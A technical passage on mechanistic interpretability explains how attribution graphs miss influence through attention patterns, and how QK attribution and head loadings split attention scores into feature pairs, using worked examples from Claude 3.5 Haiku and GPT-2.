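Ameisen and colleagues evaluate their graphs with several measures, none of which would reveal a missing pattern term. Two of these are scores for the graph itself. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the most important nodes comes from features and tokens rather than error nodes. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only whole paths that start at the input tokens. In an example graph of why the 18-layer model completes a sentence with "telephone", the completeness score is 0.80 and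 the replacement score is 0.61.

It's tempting to read 0.80 as the share of the model's computation that the graph explains, but this isn't what the score measures. To calculate it, the researchers take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to one. If $N$ is the resulting matrix, the influence of each node on every other, over paths of any length, is

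$$N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

Influence through attention patterns has no edge, so it isn't included in $N$ or in the total that the rescaling sets to one. The scores only compare the readable and unreadable parts of what the frozen model computes. In the worked example, both scores would be a perfect 1 if there were no error nodes, even though the graph attributes nothing to the feature that attracts the head's attention.

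The broader perturbation tests from the previous section compared the local replacement model with the original. The researchers added the same vector to the residual stream of both models at one token position and tracked how the disturbance spread. One layer later, the disturbances in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. But the researchers froze the attention patterns in both models for this test, so if the added vector would normally have made a head attend elsewhere, that change would not appear in either model. The test is better at detecting problems with frozen normalization, which the researchers suspect is why the sizes of the disturbances differ so much between the two models.

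In another test, they removed each feature in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured the effect on later features. The measured effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence between features in the graph. In the example plots, few pairs had low influence in the graph and a large measured effect. That is reassuring about the transcoders, but the test could not detect cases where one feature affects another by changing attention patterns, because it held those patterns fixed.

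Steering has the same weakness when attention is frozen. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that such experiments leave direct edges "nearly forced to be confirmed". With the patterns fixed, a direct edge is a product of fixed weights and the source's activation, so changing the activation must change the target's input by the predicted amount, unless something else intervenes. These experiments can test longer chains. If feature A excites B, and B excites C, then suppressing A will lower B almost automatically, and the experiment tests whether C and the output follow.

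A zero edge also passes this test. If we remove the key-side feature from the worked example with the pattern frozen, the readout stays at 0.88, which matches the zero edge. The readout falls to 0.50 only if we recompute the pattern.

Kamath and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the Aunt Sally prompt. They removed features for the name of an aunt or uncle at the first "Sally", but only from the input to the QK circuits of selected heads, so the content available for copying stayed the same. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead, a change that could not have occurred with frozen attention patterns.

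### Reconstruction error and inactive features

Attribution graphs have other gaps, and it's important not to confuse them with this one because they need different remedies.

Reconstruction error appears in the graph as error nodes, so an analyst can see where it enters and how much it contributes, and a better transcoder would reduce it. The missing pattern term would remain even with a perfect transcoder, because the result derived above depends only on the residual stream and the head's own weights. A larger dictionary can therefore raise both graph scores without explaining any attention patterns.

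Inactive features can matter when other features have suppressed them. Ameisen and colleagues found features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that promote declining to answer. Features for well-known people suppress them. When the model answers a question about Michael Jordan, part of the explanation is that the "can't answer" features are inactive, but the graph omits them because it only shows active features. To find them, the researchers compared pairs of prompts about a known and an unknown person, such as Michael Jordan and an invented "Michael Batkin", and focused on features that were active in at least one prompt of each pair.

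By contrast, a feature that attracts a head's attention can be fully active and have a node in the complete graph, but that node may have no edges that reflect its effect on attention. Pruning measures each node's influence along the existing edges, so it can delete the feature that explains why a head attended to the right word.

An analyst who suspects that an inactive feature matters can add it to the graph by hand and compute its incoming edges as usual. Adding a node doesn't help with attention, because an attention score depends jointly on a query-side and a key-side component, and an ordinary edge has only one source.

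## Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

In July 2025, Kamath and colleagues published QK attribution, a method for explaining attention scores. It splits one head's score for one pair of positions into contributions, each from a pair of components, one active at the query position and one at the key position. In the previous section's example, a feature supplied a score of 2 but had no edge in the graph. QK attribution would list that feature with each component it matched at the query position and the size of each match.

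### Multiplying out the score

The method starts by writing the residual stream as a sum of readable parts. Kamath and colleagues do this with SAEs, which they train on the residual stream at every layer. At a query position $q$ and a key position $k$, the SAE gives

$$x_q = \sum_i a_i\, d_i + b + \varepsilon_q, \qquad x_k = \sum_j c_j\, d_j + b + \varepsilon_k$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ at the query position, $c_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ at the key position, and $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the features' decoder vectors. The SAE's decoder bias $b$ is the same at every position, and the errors $\varepsilon_q$ and $\varepsilon_k$ are what the SAE fails to reconstruct.

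Putting both sums into the score formula, $x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k$, and multiplying out gives one term for every combination of a query-side part and a key-side part. For two features, the term is

$$a_i\, c_j\, g_{ij}, \qquad g_{ij} = d_i^\top W_{QK}\, d_j$$

The pair weight $g_{ij}$ measures how strongly the head's QK circuit matches feature $i$ at the query position with feature $j$ at the key position. When it is negative, the pair lowers the score. If either feature is inactive, the term is zero, so an analyst only needs to consider features that are active on the prompt.

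The biases and errors multiply out in the same way, which makes nine kinds of terms:

| | Key-side feature | Key-side bias | Key-side error |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Query-side feature** | A match between two features | An effect of the query feature that doesn't depend on the key-side features | A query feature matched with something unreadable |
| **Query-side bias** | An effect of the key feature that doesn't depend on the query-side features | A constant | A constant matched with something unreadable |
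| **Query-side error** | A key feature matched with something unreadable | Something unreadable matched with a constant | Unreadable on both sides |

All these terms add up exactly to the attention score, because multiplying out a product of sums involves no approximation and the errors contain everything that the features and the bias miss. This is true for any SAE, though a poor one puts more of the score into the error terms. The split doesn't require frozen attention patterns, because it stops at the score, before the softmax.

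A term that pairs the query-side bias with a key-side feature makes the head attend more (or less) to that feature, whatever the current token is. Ge and colleagues found a clear case in GPT-2 small, where the head that contributes most to their inside-bracket feature attends to earlier square brackets from any token. They attribute this mainly to a bias term interacting with the bracket features. Their SAEs have no bias, so this bias comes from the model's parameters. Many models add constants to their queries and keys, which an analyst can include in the bias terms.

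### A worked example with two features on each side

Suppose two features are active at the query position, with activations of 2 and 1, and two at the key position, with activations of 3 and 1. Leave out biases and errors. The pair weights are 0.5 and 0 for the first query feature, and −0.1 and 0.8 for the second:

| | Key feature 1 (activation 3) | Key feature 2 (activation 1) | Total for the query feature |
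|---|---|---|---|
| **Query feature 1 (activation 2)** | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3.0 | 2 × 1 × 0 = 0 | 3.0 |
| **Query feature 2 (activation 1)** | 1 × 3 × (−0.1) = −0.3 | 1 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 0.5 |
| **Total for the key feature** | 2.7 | 0.8 | **3.5** |

The score is 3.5, and most of it comes from the match between query feature 1 and key feature 1.

Each total is also the amount by which the score would fall if one removed that feature alone, so it measures how much a single feature matters. Without query feature 1, the score would be 0.5, which is 3.0 lower. Without key feature 1, it would be 0.8, which is 2.7 lower.

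Adding the query totals to the key totals counts every pair twice, once in its row and once in its column. Each set already sums to the real score of 3.5, so all four totals sum to 7.0. The totals for query feature 1 and key feature 1 add up to 5.7, but removing both features lowers the score by only 2.7, because the 3.0 they produce jointly is removed just once. Giving each feature half of every pair it belongs to produces a single list of all four features that sums to 3.5. The equal split is a convention, since neither feature would contribute anything to the pair without the other.

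Totals also hide which features match. A different grid, with contributions of 2.2 and 0.8 in the top row and 0.5 and 0 in the bottom row, has the same totals. In that grid, query feature 1 matches both key features, but query feature 2 does not match key feature 2. Kamath and colleagues' interface therefore offers one list of feature pairs and another of each feature's total contribution.

### Normalization and position

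QK attribution holds the normalization divisor at its value on the prompt, much as attribution graphs do. Kamath and colleagues apply this fixed normalization to each feature's vector and put any constant it adds into the bias terms. All feature pairs for the same two positions share the same divisors, so normalization doesn't change which pair's contribution is largest, though it can change how that contribution compares with the same pair's contribution elsewhere in the text.

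Treating the divisors as constants keeps the sum exact for the prompt, but it makes the predicted effect of removing a feature approximate. If removing key feature 1 from the example also shrinks the stream at that position by 20%, the model divides by a smaller number, and the remaining contribution rises from 0.8 to 1.0. The score then falls by 2.5 instead of 2.7.

Without a prompt, there is no divisor to hold constant. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) computed pair weights directly from the weights of the SAE and the next attention layer. They normalized each feature's vector separately, which they acknowledge is only an approximation because the model normalizes the whole stream at once. To check how much this matters, they compared the resulting feature ranking with one computed without normalization. Across 128 heads in Gemma-2-9B, the average rank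 correlation per layer was between about 0.88 and 0.98. This is reassuring, though neither ranking uses the normalization that the model would apply on real text.

They also tested the weights on text. They picked features whose pair weights suggested a specialized role in some head, and removed each one on a prompt where it was highly active. For comparison, they removed another feature of similar size at the same token. Removing the specialized feature typically had at least 43 times as large an effect on the head's attention for features on the query side, and 9 to 37 times as large for those on the key side. So even approximate pair weights are a good guide to which features affect a head.

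Position is harder to handle. GPT-2 adds a vector for each position to the residual stream, so Ge and colleagues could treat it as one more component, with its own terms in the score. Models with rotary position embeddings instead rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on the token's position. If $R_n$ is the rotation for a distance of $n$ tokens, the score becomes

$$s(q,k) = x_q^\top W_Q^\top R_{k-q}\, W_K\, x_k$$

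For any one pair of positions, the matrix in the middle is constant, so the terms still add up to the score. But the pair weights now depend on the distance between the tokens. Suppose two features match only through one pair of coordinates, which rotates by one radian per token. If their pair weight is 1 at a distance of zero, it is 0.54 at one token and −0.99 at three. The same two features would raise the score at one distance and lower it at another, and the list of pairs would not include any information about position. *Handling Bias and RoPE in QK Attention with a Unified Geometric View* (2026) tries to avoid this by keeping one fixed matrix for the head even when its attention includes biases and rotary terms.

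### How many pairs there are

If each position has 100 active features, the score for one head and one pair of positions splits into 10,000 feature pairs. A 50-token prompt has 1,275 pairs of positions, and GPT-2 small, which is tiny by current standards, has 144 heads. Splitting every score would produce about 1.8 billion contributions.

Each contribution takes little compute. Multiplying the active features' vectors by $W_Q$ and $W_K$ gives a short vector for each feature, and each pair then takes one dot product. Reading the results is the bottleneck. Kamath and colleagues sort the terms by size and show a description next to each feature, so a reader can start with the largest. They also look only at heads that carried an edge of interest in the attribution graph, which avoids most of the 1.8 billion terms.

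The number of pairs depends heavily on how one divides up the residual stream. In Ge and colleagues' SAEs for the stream just before attention in GPT-2 small, the average number of active features per token rises from about 7 in the first layer to about 121 in the last, which gives roughly 50 and 14,600 pairs per score. But to analyze attention scores, they expressed the stream as the sum of the features from every earlier attention and MLP layer. Their figures imply about 1,360 active features per token by the tenth layer, and almost two million pairs per score. The advantage of this method is that each pair shows which layers wrote its two features.

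A long list of feature pairs need not be a problem if a few pairs dominate it or if the pairs follow a simple pattern, but whether they do seems to vary. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) tried to summarize attention layers as rules. Relatively simple rules approximated some features reasonably well, but other features were hard to describe concisely.

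### Forerunners from 2024

Kamath and colleagues were not the first to split attention scores this way, and they credit several earlier projects.

In the second step of their analysis, Ge and colleagues split the attention scores of the important heads in their circuits. One of their prompts contains the word "WebM" twice and ends after the second "Web", which GPT-2 small completes with "M". A head in the sixth layer attends from the second "Web" to the first "M". The largest contributions to its score pair a "Web" feature at the query position with features at the key position that are active when the previous token is "Web". They traced those key-side features back to a head in the third layer that attends to the previous token, and split that head's score too. The main contributors to that score were features that collect information from the position embeddings.

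Ge and colleagues also studied the indirect-object task, as in the earlier example where John gives Mary a bag. The answer is "Mary" whether the prompt begins with "When Mary and John" or "When John and Mary", and earlier research had treated the two versions alike. They found that both versions use the same heads but different features. When "Mary" comes second, the heads that copy the name match a query-side feature for retrieving the name after "and" with a key-side feature that marks such names. When "Mary" comes first, the key-side feature instead marks a person or object likely to be the main topic. The heads' attention patterns alone would not reveal this difference. The finding rests on a close reading of two prompts, and Ge and colleagues call their account simplified and non-rigorous.

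Another project from that year used SAEs trained on attention outputs. According to Kamath and colleagues, it examined features that one head's OV circuit passes on and that then match key-side features in a later head's QK circuit. Suppose that the earlier head attends from position $q$ to position $p$ with weight $A(q,p)$, and that feature $i$ is active at $p$. The feature's contribution to the later head's score, when matched with feature $j$ at the key position, is

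$$a_i\, A(q,p)\, \big(W_{OV}\, d_i\big)^\top W_{QK}\, d_j\, c_j$$

where $W_{OV}$ belongs to the earlier head and $W_{QK}$ to the later one. This shows how information from a third position can influence where a head attends.

In *Decomposing the QK circuit with bilinear sparse dictionary learning*, Wynroe and Sharkey (2024) argued that much of the variation in queries and keys makes no difference to attention, because it only affects scores so low that the softmax reduces them to almost zero. An SAE trained to reconstruct everything wastes capacity on this variation. They therefore trained two small transcoders for each of three layers in GPT-2 small, one for queries and one for keys, mainly to reproduce the attention patterns. Only 14 to 20 features per transcoder were active on a typical token, so one score splits into a few hundred pairs rather than 10,000.

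Next, they looked for the pairs that matter. Each transcoder had 2,400 features, so a layer with 12 heads had about 69 million pair weights. They trained a mask over these weights, with one penalty for changing the attention patterns and another for each weight it kept. The mask removed more than 99.9% of the weights, leaving between 25,000 and 51,000 per layer, and the reconstructed patterns remained highly accurate.

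Most of the 99.9% of weights that were removed could not have affected attention, because between 80% and 95% of the features in each transcoder had stopped activating during training. With at most 480 working features on each side, a layer has no more than about 2.8 million weights that could affect anything, so the mask kept at least about 1% of those. That is still a large reduction, and it suggests that most feature pairs in these layers hardly affect attention. It's unclear whether the method can scale, because it starts from the full table of pair weights, which Wynroe and Sharkey point out could become too large if bigger models need much bigger transcoders. They also found many of the features and pairs very hard to interpret.

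### How the dictionary affects the result

These projects used different dictionaries, and a different dictionary can give a different explanation of the same score. In the worked example, if the SAE had never learned query feature 2, that feature's direction and its contributions of −0.3 and 0.8 would be part of the query-side error. The score would still be 3.5, but 0.5 of it would come from a component we can't interpret. If a larger SAE had instead split key feature 1 into two more specific features, they might contribute 1.8 and 1.2 instead of 3.0. Both would still be near the top of the list, but a finer split could divide an important match into many small terms that no one looks at.

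Whether something is represented as a feature or as part of a bias can also depend on the dictionary. Wynroe and Sharkey found a query feature that is active on a large share of tokens and makes several heads attend to the marker at the start of the text, where attention often has little effect. Another dictionary might represent something so common as part of its bias. An analyst would then conclude that the heads attend to the marker by default rather than because of a feature.

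Errors matter more for attention scores because they enter on both the query and key sides. If the features account for 90% of what a head reads at the query position and 90% at the key position, pairs of features account for only 81% of the score. Variance explained, the usual measure of an SAE's quality, is a poor guide to these percentages. In GPT-2 small, the SAEs that Ge and colleagues trained on the stream before attention explain about 99% of the variance in the first layer and 86% in the last, but each head compresses the stream from 768 numbers to 64. The 14% left unexplained in the last layer might lie mostly in directions that the head discards, or it might include the information that the head matches. The safest check is to add up the error terms for the score in question, which QK attribution makes easy.

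It's also possible to split a score without training a dictionary. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a property that they suspect a head uses, and collect two sets of query and key vectors. The property matches in one set and doesn't match in the other, and everything else stays as similar as possible. They then compute

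$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{q}\,\mathbf{k}^\top \mid \text{match}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{q}\,\mathbf{k}^\top \mid \text{no match}\big]$$

where $\mathbf{q}$ and $\mathbf{k}$ are the head's query and key vectors. A singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$, which finds the directions in which a matrix has the largest effect, gives a small set of directions for the property in query space and another in key space.

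In one experiment, they gave Llama 3.1-8B Instruct lists of objects in labeled boxes and asked which box contained a particular object, such as the jam. A head can find the right box by the object's position in the list or by the object's identity. Position usually took up 2 or 3 directions and identity 9 or 10. To test these directions, they swapped the corresponding parts of two boxes' key vectors. Swapping both parts moved most of the attention to the other box, while swapping the same number of random directions had almost no effect.

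They then split the query vector into a part for place, a part for identity and a remainder. Since the score is linear in the query, it splits in the same way:

$$s = s_{\text{place}} + s_{\text{identity}} + s_{\text{remainder}}$$

The remainder has the same role as the error terms in QK attribution and keeps the sum exact. In one example, identity contributed more than place to the head's scores, although Lee and colleagues note that this may be because identity has more directions. The place and identity directions can also overlap, and whichever part is removed from the query first gets credit for the overlap. Lee and colleagues removed place first because it has fewer directions.

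This method does not require training an SAE, but it can only find properties that a researcher thought to test. When Lee and colleagues applied it to heads that pick out items of a given category from a list, swapping the category directions moved only some of the attention. They suspect that the heads also use features that their comparison did not isolate.

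## Which heads carried an edge

Splitting an attention score explains why one head attended to one position, but an analyst first needs to know which head's score to split. On the Aunt Sally prompt, every head in the model has a score between the second "Aunt" and the first "Sally". Some of those heads may barely attend to "Sally", and others may copy something from it that doesn't affect the output, so explaining their scores wouldn't show why the model predicted "Sally".

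According to Kamath and colleagues, the most similar earlier study took its list of important heads from another group's manual analysis of the same task. Researchers have studied very few tasks that closely, so Kamath and colleagues start from the attribution graph instead. For each edge, they calculate the part that each attention head carried, which they call the head loading.

### Too many paths between distant features

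Head loadings are hard to compute in a transcoder graph, because each edge sums over every path between its two features, including paths through several heads. Suppose ten attention layers with 16 heads each lie between the features. In each layer, a path can go through any of the 16 heads or stay on the residual connection, so it has 17 options. Over ten layers, this gives

$$17^{10} \approx 2.0 \times 10^{12}$$

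or about two trillion combinations. This doesn't count the different positions that a path can visit on the way. If the target is five tokens after the source, including those positions raises the total to about 3,300 trillion. Backpropagation gives only their sum, not the separate terms.

An analyst could consider only the paths that go through a single head. The example has only 160 of these, and Dunefsky and colleagues had already derived the contribution of one head. This works well unless chains of heads contribute a lot to the edge, in which case most of the edge remains unexplained. Kamath and colleagues suggest that a search algorithm might find the important chains, but leave this for future work.

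Cross-layer transcoders don't solve the problem, even though their features write directly to later layers. What a feature writes just before the target's layer passes through only one attention layer, but what it writes in its own layer still passes through all ten. Since the edge adds up all these writes, the number of combinations in the example actually rises slightly:

$$17^{10} + 17^9 + \dots + 17 \approx 2.1 \times 10^{12}$$

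Cross-layer transcoders shorten chains of MLP features, but the paths here are chains of attention heads.

It is possible to compute one head's share of an edge without listing the paths. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, compute the edge once as usual and once with head $h$ blocked, so that no influence passes through it. The head's share is the difference:

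$$E_{s \to t}(h) = E_{s \to t} - E_{s \to t}^{\,\text{without } h}$$

This equals the contribution of all the paths that go through $h$. It requires one extra calculation per head rather than one per path.

However, these shares overlap. Suppose an edge of 1.0 consists of 0.3 through head A alone, 0.2 through head B alone, and 0.5 through A and then B. Blocking A lowers the edge by 0.8 and blocking B lowers it by 0.7, so their shares total 1.5. B's share doesn't show which of B's scores to split, because B may have attended to the source's position or to an intermediate position where A had put the information. Draye and colleagues can separate these cases by blocking one pair of positions at a time instead of a whole head, but this takes many more calculations.

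Even when we can compute every head's share, there may be too many heads to study. Draye and colleagues gave GPT-2 the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is" and looked at the edges from features for "large" to the output "small". Accounting for 80% of the attribution took more than forty of the model's 144 heads. In a version they had retrained to use far fewer attention connections, five heads were enough. The retraining also cut the time to compute the shares for one graph from several hours to several minutes.

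### Features at every layer

Kamath and colleagues avoid the path problem by making the edges shorter. They place features at every layer, which they call checkpointing, so no edge passes through more than one attention layer. A connection that spanned ten attention layers becomes a chain of shorter edges, each with at most 16 head terms if a layer has 16 heads. The terms can't overlap, because no path within an edge goes through two heads.

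Checkpointing also determines which score to split. When a head carries an edge between two positions, the source must be at the key position and the target at the query position, so each head has exactly one relevant score.

The drawback is a longer graph, because a concept that stays in the residual stream for ten layers can appear as ten nodes. Cross-layer transcoders help to avoid this repetition.

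Kamath and colleagues experimented with three ways to do this:

| Option | What the features reconstruct | Influence through MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-token transcoders for attention, with ordinary transcoders for MLPs | The output of each attention layer, using a learned mixture of heads for each feature | Linear |
| SAEs on attention outputs, with transcoders for MLPs | The output of each attention layer | Linear |
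| SAEs on the residual stream | The whole stream at each layer | Not linear |

(Researchers also use the term "head loading" for the learned mixture of heads in a multi-token transcoder. That mixture is the same on every prompt, whereas an edge's head loadings are specific to one edge on one prompt.)

Some of the same researchers had already tried combining SAEs on attention outputs with cross-layer transcoders. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues found that this let them locate each attention step at a particular layer and position, and inspect a readable feature for it. But it helped less than they had expected, because the new features often resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from them. Jermyn and colleagues describe these results as preliminary.

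Kamath and colleagues chose SAEs on the residual stream because the other two options accumulate error across layers. If the features describe only what each layer adds, the stream at a late layer is a sum of many imperfect reconstructions and contains all their errors. An SAE on the stream instead reconstructs the whole vector directly at its own layer. With the other options, Kamath and colleagues found that overall errors were larger and error nodes dominated the attributions. Such a graph might show which heads carried an edge but not what they carried.

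### The head-loading formula

Take a source feature $s$ at position $k$ and a target feature $t$ at position $q$ in the next layer. The loading of head $h$ on the edge between them is

$$L_h = a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^\top O_h V_h\, v_s\right) A_h(q,k)$$

Here $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the two features, and $v_s$ and $v_t$ are their SAE decoder vectors. $V_h$ and $O_h$ are the head's value and output matrices, so $O_h V_h$ is its OV circuit, and $A_h(q,k)$ is the weight the head gives to position $k$ on the prompt. The expression in parentheses measures how well the head's OV circuit turns the source's direction into the target's direction.

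Suppose the source has an activation of 2 and the target has an activation of 3, and that three heads attend to the source's position:

| Head | Attention weight | OV match | Head loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.40 | 2 × 3 × 0.40 × 0.7 = 1.68 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.05 | 2 × 3 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.27 |
| C | 0.1 | −0.50 | 2 × 3 × (−0.50) × 0.1 = −0.30 |

Head A carries almost the whole edge, but head B attends most strongly to the source. An analyst who chose heads by their attention patterns would wrongly start with head B.

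Kamath and colleagues compute head loadings using decoder vectors at both ends, so a head loading is not simply one head's share of a transcoder edge, which uses the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector. The transcoder edge uses the target's encoder because the local replacement model reads the stream through it. An SAE is only a tool for finding out which features are active, and the model's own computation doesn't go through it, so they ignore the SAE's encoder.

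The formula also includes the target's activation, which a transcoder edge leaves out. The activation multiplies the loadings of all heads on an edge by the same number, so it doesn't change their ranking. It does affect comparisons between edges into different targets, because a more active target gets larger loadings.

Because of these choices, a head loading measures how far the vector that the head copied from the source points along the target's direction, whereas transcoder edges and the biases add up to the target's pre-activation. The loading may differ from the head's effect on the target's activation, for example if the SAE's encoder attributes part of that vector to a similar feature.

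The loadings still treat the attention pattern as a constant. A head that could have carried the edge but attended elsewhere has a loading close to zero, so it won't appear near the top of the list, even if the reason it attended elsewhere is important.

### Attention, MLP and residual parts

The head loadings add up to the attention part of an edge. Kamath and colleagues divide the rest into a residual part and an MLP part:

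$$E_{s \to t} = \underbrace{\delta_{qk}\, a_s\, a_t\, v_t^\top v_s}_{\text{residual}} + \underbrace{\sum_h L_h}_{\text{attention}} + \underbrace{E_{\text{MLP}}}_{\text{MLP}}$$

The residual part is the share of the source's direction that stays in the residual stream, so it is zero when the two features are at different positions. The MLP part is the influence that passes through the MLP between the two layers. One can estimate it from the MLP's gradient on the prompt.

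In models where the MLP reads the stream after attention has written to it, influence can pass through a head and then through the MLP of the same layer. The head-loading formula counts only what the head writes directly in the target's direction, so it can underrate a head whose output matters mainly after the MLP has transformed it.

SAEs on the residual stream are at a disadvantage with the MLP part, because no transcoder replaces the MLP between two SAE features. A gradient through that MLP can mislead in much the same way as a gradient through a softmax.

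Some neurons output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. If feature A contributes 2 to such a neuron's input and feature B contributes −1.5, the output is 0.5. The gradient is 1, which gives A an attribution of 2. But if we remove A, the output falls by only 0.5, because it can't go below zero. If B contributed −2.1 instead, the neuron would be off and the gradient would be 0. Both features would get an attribution of 0, even though removing B would raise the output to 2.

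Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their attributions through MLPs may be uninterpretable or very specific to the prompt. On a slightly different prompt, other neurons may be active, so the edge between two features can change even if their activations don't. The head loadings don't have this problem, because attention is linear once its pattern is frozen. For outputs that depend mainly on MLPs, such as the choice between "a" and "an" in the accountant example, a transcoder graph is probably still better.

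Integrated gradients can reduce the error here too. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) applies them to graphs of SAE features at successive layers, which trace how a model detects a concept vector added to its activations. The method adds up the effects as the vector's strength rises from zero. In the first neuron example, raising A from 0 to 2 in small steps would give the correct answer of 0.5, because the gradient is 0 until A reaches 1.5 and 1 after that. However, the result depends on which activations the analyst varies and where they start.

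### From an edge to a tested explanation

Head loadings and QK attribution together give a procedure for explaining why information moved from one position to another. The first step is to pick an edge between two positions, usually a strong one that matters for the output. On the Aunt Sally prompt, Kamath and colleagues traced the inputs to the "Sally" logit and to features at the second "Aunt" that promote it, and found edges from "Sally" features at the first "Sally".

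The next step is to rank the heads by their loadings on those edges. A small set of heads carried most of the connection, but there is no natural cutoff for how many to keep. For their steering experiment, Kamath and colleagues took the heads with high loadings, roughly 3–10% of all heads.

They then broke down those heads' scores between the second "Aunt" and the first "Sally" into contributions from SAE features. The breakdown uses every feature active at the two positions, so it can recover one that pruning removed from the graph. The heads seemed to combine two searches, one for any name and another for names of aunts and uncles.

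The last step is to test this explanation by steering. On this prompt, removing the aunt-or-uncle features from the selected heads' QK circuits stopped the model from repeating "Sally". The removal was almost certain to lower those heads' attention scores, but the softmax output might have barely changed, or the model might have repeated "Sally" anyway. When the researchers froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, steering fewer than half as many heads was enough. They suspect this is because other heads otherwise compensate.

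The features that explain a score are active at particular positions and layers, so an analyst can trace the edges into those features and repeat the procedure. For example, to find out how the first "Sally" came to carry information about "Aunt", Kamath and colleagues looked at the edges between those two tokens and split the scores of the heads that carried them.

Tracing stops when most of a feature's input comes from error nodes. In a 2025 review by researchers from five organizations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues say that attribution graphs often contain too many error nodes to trace the important circuits. They also note that nobody had yet reproduced the attention method on open-source models.

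## Circuits that appear once attention is explained

Kamath and colleagues applied this procedure to prompts where the output of Claude 3.5 Haiku depends on where its attention heads attend. Several of these prompts already had attribution graphs with frozen attention patterns, but those graphs explained very little. Most of the new explanations are each based on a single prompt, or on a pair of prompts that differ by one word, and they don't report how often these explanations hold on similar prompts. Steering is therefore the main check on whether an explanation is right, even for the prompt it came from.

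### Induction on the Aunt Sally prompt

Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". This is induction, in which a model predicts that a repeated word will be followed by the same word as before. Induction heads, the attention heads responsible, appear even in models with two attention layers and no MLPs.

In those small models, induction takes two steps. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it, so the position of "Sally" holds the information that the previous token was "Aunt". A head in the second layer then attends from the second "Aunt" to "Sally", because this information matches the current token, and copies "Sally" forward.

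Freezing attention patterns hides the match between the two "Aunts" even in a small model. Ameisen and colleagues say their method might be seen as a regression in this respect, because earlier methods could explain induction. Their graph for Haiku has a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, but it can't show whether this much larger model uses the same two steps.

Kamath and colleagues found evidence of both steps, though neither quite matches the version in small models. In the copying step, the heads search for any name and for names of aunts and uncles, which is looser than matching the exact word "Aunt". If the text also mentioned an Uncle Bob, these two searches alone might not be enough to pick the right name.

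Other heads in Haiku also match loosely. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) describe a tool for inspecting attention heads and use it to examine induction heads throughout the model. Induction heads in early layers often copy literally, while those in the middle layers can match related words, such as "aunt" and "uncle".

When Kamath and colleagues used steering to disable the search for names of aunts and uncles, the model switched to generic aunt names. It could evidently still predict that an aunt's name should come next, so the intervention seems to have blocked only this particular name.

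### How other heads compensate

To get this result, Kamath and colleagues had to steer roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, which is a lot for copying one name. They suspect the cause is the "hydra head" effect, in which one head stops attending to a token and a head in a later layer starts attending to it.

A made-up example shows why this makes steering harder. Suppose head A gives "Sally" an attention weight of 0.8 and adds 2.0 to the "Sally" logit. Head B, in a later layer, gives it a weight of only 0.1 and adds 0.2. We steer head A so that its weight falls to 0.1, and head B responds by raising its own weight to 0.7:

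| | Head A adds | Head B adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before steering** | 2.00 | 0.20 | 2.20 |
| **After steering, head B free to respond** | 0.25 | 1.40 | 1.65 |
| **After steering, head B's pattern frozen** | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Head A carries most of the information, but steering it alone removes only a quarter of the total. To stop the model from predicting "Sally", we would also have to steer head B.

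Head B would also have a low head loading, because it barely attended to "Sally" on the original prompt. Its importance becomes clear only after head A has changed.

Kamath and colleagues needed fewer than half as many heads once they froze the other heads' patterns. This supports their explanation that the other heads compensate, because the frozen heads could still carry whatever they carried on the original prompt, and freezing removed only their ability to respond. However, the researchers describe compensation as a hypothesis and leave closer study to future work.

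Freezing prevents attention from changing, which is useful in this experiment but causes trouble in an attribution graph. If we freeze the other heads, we learn what the selected heads contribute on their own, and if we let the other heads respond, we learn what the whole model does without that contribution. Both results are correct, but they can differ a lot, so a steering result is hard to interpret unless we know which attention patterns were fixed.

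### The earlier step, from "Aunt" to "Sally"

The copying step depends on the first "Sally" already carrying information about the word before it. Kamath and colleagues found many edges between the first "Aunt" and the first "Sally", but most of them connected an "Aunt" feature to a "last token was Aunt" feature. The same subset of heads carried nearly all the strong edges.

The QK attributions for these heads were also similar to each other. The main contribution came from "first name" features on the query token "Sally" matching "title preceding name" features on the key token "Aunt". The title features are also active on words such as "Mr.". These heads attend to the previous token here apparently because a name matches a title, not simply because the tokens are adjacent.

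This explanation must be incomplete. If a text mentions Mr. Jones and then Aunt Sally, "Sally" matches both titles, but the head should attend to the nearer one. Position presumably determines which title it attends to, but Kamath and colleagues left positional information out of their analysis. They also report no steering experiment for this step, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the copying step.

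### Independent matches in "Aunt Mary Sue"

An attention score can depend on several feature matches at once. Kamath and colleagues changed the aunt's name to Mary Sue and ended the prompt after the second "Aunt Mary", which Haiku completes with "Sue". Matches between "Mary" features at the query position and "token after Mary" features at the key position contributed to the scores. So did matches between "name of aunt or uncle" features, which were active at both positions.

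The cross terms were weak. For example, "Mary" features at the query position did not interact strongly with "name of aunt or uncle" features at the key position. With invented numbers, the contributions might look like this:

| | Key side: "token after Mary" | Key side: "name of aunt or uncle" |
|---|---|---|
| **Query side: "Mary"** | 2.0 | 0.1 |
| **Query side: "name of aunt or uncle"** | 0.1 | 1.5 |

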